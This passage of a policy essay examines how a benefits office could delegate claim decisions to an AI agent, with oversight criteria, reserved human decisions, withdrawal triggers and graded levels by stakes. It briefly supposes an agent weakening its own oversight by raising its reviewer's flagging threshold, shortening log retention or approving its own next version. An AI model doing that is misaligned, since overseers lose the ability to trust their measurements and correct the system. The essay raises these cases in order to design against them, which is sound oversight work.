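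Article 14 is better than a plain requirement for human approval because it names automation bias as a problem. But an overseer can know about automation bias and still have it. An office could train its caseworkers about it, give them a stop button and never find out how many wrong refusals they failed to stop. EU data protection law also restricts solely automated decisions with legal effects, so the office needs a legal basis before it lets the agent refuse claims alone.

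| Criterion | M-25-21 | SR 26-2 (excludes agents) | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated claims | Purpose and expected benefit | Clear statement of purpose | – |
| Second writer | – | – | – |
| Measured detection | Monitoring and periodic human review, but no detection rate | Comparison with real outcomes | Ability to notice anomalies |
| Timely remedy | Timely human review and appeal | Procedures for responding to problems | Ability to intervene and reverse |
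| Outside access | Independent reviewer inside the agency | Independent experts, who may be employees | – |
| Lower loss than the alternative | Comparison with the existing process | – | – |
| Withdrawal | Stop uses that don't comply | Adjust or rebuild a model that gets worse | Ability to override |

Other articles of the AI Act fill some of the blanks in the last column. But none of the three rules requires a second writer, so an institution could comply with all of them and still rely on a log that nobody outside the vendor has checked.

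### What refusing to delegate costs

In the benefits example, errors cost about a million euros a year more if caseworkers keep making the decisions than if the decisions are delegated, provided the unrecorded decisions are as good as the rest. That is about 82,000 euros for each month of delay. People also wait longer when caseworkers make every decision, and a family without savings may need a correct answer soon.

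OPM makes a similar argument about hiring. Its memo cites problems with efficiency and quality when agencies make little use of AI, and ExecutiveGov quotes OPM's chief information officer as saying that using AI to complement human judgement "leads to better outcomes". OPM is promoting the technology, so its opinion is not strong evidence of the benefit. But agencies that avoid AI entirely because some uses are high-impact may well be giving up something useful.

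AI companies feel this delay strongly. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's report that "Claude sessions amount to around 80% idly waiting for human input". They explain that the pressure to remove human steps grows as agents take over more of a process, because the remaining human steps account for most of the delay and removing each one saves proportionally more time than removing the one before. The final human check is therefore the most tempting to remove, even if it is also the most important.

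A company competing with others may have commercial reasons to give in to that pressure, but a benefits office has no competitor, so it can wait a few weeks for a sample.

Better checks can also make delegation possible sooner. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus report from a meeting of researchers, companies and governments in Singapore, conclude that uncertainty about agents' reliability and security is holding back their adoption. If so, an office that pays for a second writer and seeded tests gains the evidence it needs to use the agent more.

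### Decisions to keep in human hands

Three kinds of decision at the benefits office should stay with people, for different reasons, even if an agent makes fewer errors.

An action that nobody can undo, such as sending a medical file to an outsider, fails the fourth criterion however good the review is, unless the office delays the action long enough for someone to check it.

People should also keep control of decisions about the checks themselves. If the agent could raise the score at which the automated reviewer flags a claim, shorten how long logs are kept, or approve its own next version, the office could no longer rely on any of its measurements. Pistillo and colleagues list decisions that AI companies might reserve for people. These include weakening the oversight of agents, approving costly training runs, deploying models, and using risk assessments to decide whether to delay or pause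 development. They report that Anthropic is considering requiring human approval of "certain decisions" but has not said which ones.

The third kind is a serious accusation, such as fraud, where the argument for a human decision is moral. Someone the state accuses of dishonesty arguably has a right to face a person who has considered the evidence and will answer for the conclusion. An opponent could reply that an innocent claimant would prefer the more accurate judge, human or not, and statistics alone can't settle that disagreement. The office can reduce the conflict by letting the agent recommend dropping a case but never recommend accusing someone. A caseworker then forms her own view of the remaining cases.

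A list of reserved decisions only helps if the agent can't make them. The office should remove the relevant tools and permissions instead of telling the agent not to use them. Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to disclose every case in which an agent made a reserved decision. The office could find such cases by checking whether a named person approved each outgoing file and rule change on its second writers' lists.

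The list should also be short. If the office reserves 50 kinds of decision, caseworkers will face so many requests that they may approve them without thinking, and the few that need judgement will get no more attention than the rest.

### When to withdraw delegation

Before the agent starts work, the office should decide what would make it stop the agent, because people are slow to change their minds about a system they trust. In the experiment reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who believed more strongly in an AI's accuracy were more likely to hand decisions to it. When they saw new evidence, they changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as probability theory prescribes. Knowing more about AI had no reliable effect on how much they delegated.

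After a bad month that warrants lowering her confidence in the agent from 90 to 70 percent, a manager might lower it only to about 80 and leave the agent running. The participants worked on grammar, travel and image questions, so the exact fraction may not apply to managers. But a written trigger doesn't depend on how quickly a manager loses confidence.

The benefits office could use triggers like these:

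| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| More than 20 letters in a day have no log entry | Stop the process that sent them and re-decide the claims |
| The automated reviewer flags none of the week's planted errors | Hold refusal letters until the test team finds the cause |
| Three confirmed errors have the same cause | Stop the agent for every claim the cause could affect |
| Caseworkers find four or more errors in a monthly random sample of 100 claims | Return all refusals to staff |
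| The oldest unread flag has waited more than a week | Stop new refusals until caseworkers catch up |
| The vendor changes the model or the harness | Require approval until the new version passes the test on closed claims |

Triggers also go off by chance. With four planted errors a week and a 60 percent detection rate, the second trigger would go off about once a year even if nothing were wrong. Its response is therefore mild, a hold that delays some letters by a day or two. The monthly sample has a more drastic response, so it needs a limit that is rarely reached by chance. If 1 percent of decisions are wrong, a sample of 100 contains four or more errors only about once every four or five years.

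The same sample reaches the limit in about three months out of four if the error rate rises to 5 percent, but in only about one month out of three if it rises to 3 percent. The office could lower the limit to three errors, but it would then stop a normally working agent about once a year. It can use the loss comparison to decide between more false stops and slower detection.

US agencies recently had to apply a rule of this kind when M-25-21 required them to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact uses by 3 April 2026 or stop using the AI. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on compliance for 90 deployed uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. So agencies can withdraw a system, at least when they face a deadline.

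Other agencies kept using systems that had not met every requirement. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that the monitoring protocols and independent review were unfinished. The State Department's inventory did not describe an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. Some agencies also reclassified uses, which removes the obligation without changing the system. Someone other than the system's owner needs to decide whether a trigger has been met.

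The office also has to be able to cope without the agent, which decides about 1,920 claims a week. At an hour per claim, doing that work by hand would take about 55 full-time caseworkers. If the office has dismissed those caseworkers, its managers will have a strong reason to ignore a trigger.

The office could have caseworkers keep deciding a random 10 percent of claims. This would take 10,000 hours a year, a noticeable part of the time saved, but it would maintain their skills and provide current decisions to compare with the agent's. It would still not be enough for a long stoppage, since about 6,900 claims would be waiting after four weeks without the agent. The office should plan which claims to decide first, and could provisionally pay households without savings until a caseworker decides their claims.

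### Matching delegation to stakes and reversibility

The Dutch benefits office uses a simple form of graded delegation for housing benefit, in which an algorithm pays the clear cases and officials handle the rest. The office could add more levels, based on how much harm a mistake causes and how long there is to undo it.

| Action | If the agent gets it wrong | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a missing payslip | Short delay | Agent acts alone; staff check a small sample |
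| Approve a claim, with a payment limit in code | Lost public money, or a debt for the household | Agent acts alone; staff review afterwards |
| Refuse a household with savings | Reversible for about three months | Agent decides; the letter waits two days so that caseworkers can read any flag first |
| Refuse a household without savings, or stop its payments | Reversible for about three weeks | Caseworker decides before seeing the agent's answer |
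| Send a medical file outside the office | Irreversible | Caseworker decides and sends it |
| Accuse someone of fraud, or change the rules, the monitoring or the triggers | Serious harm to one person, or undetected harm to many | People only; the agent has no permission |

Ordinary code should assign each claim to a level, using facts from the form. If the agent assigned the level itself, it could mistakenly list a household as having savings, and the claim would get the weaker check. If the form doesn't mention savings, the office should assume there are none.

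Caseworkers who see only difficult refusals might come to expect that every claim they receive should be refused. The office can prevent this by mixing in some claims that the agent would have approved. This takes extra hours, but the caseworkers' answers also help the office measure wrong approvals, which almost nobody complains about.

The office should publish the level for each kind of action instead of an overall figure. Pistillo and colleagues warn that an average degree of automation can hide whole lines of research in which AI leads every task. Similarly, an office could truthfully report that caseworkers decide 20 percent of claims even if nobody there ever looks at a refusal.

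For the first few months, staff can make all the decisions and compare them with the agent's. The agent then handles 1,000 real claims of the least risky kind. Even if it got every one wrong and nobody noticed, the errors would cost 2 million euros at the average rate. Bengio and colleagues recommend a similarly gradual release, modelled on clinical trials, for studying AI's effects on mental health. US federal policy exempts small, time-limited pilots from the minimum practices where following them isn't practicable. The office should still have its second writers and planted errors in place from the first claim, because a pilot without them would produce little evidence for the next step.

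After that, the office can move one kind of action at a time to a freer level, once that kind has met all seven criteria at its current level for long enough to measure them. It should move an action back as soon as a trigger goes off. Some kinds of claim may never move, because there are too few of them to test. Foster families file only 50 claims a year, so even after a year without errors, the true error rate could be almost 6 percent. Leaving those claims with caseworkers takes about 50 hours a year.
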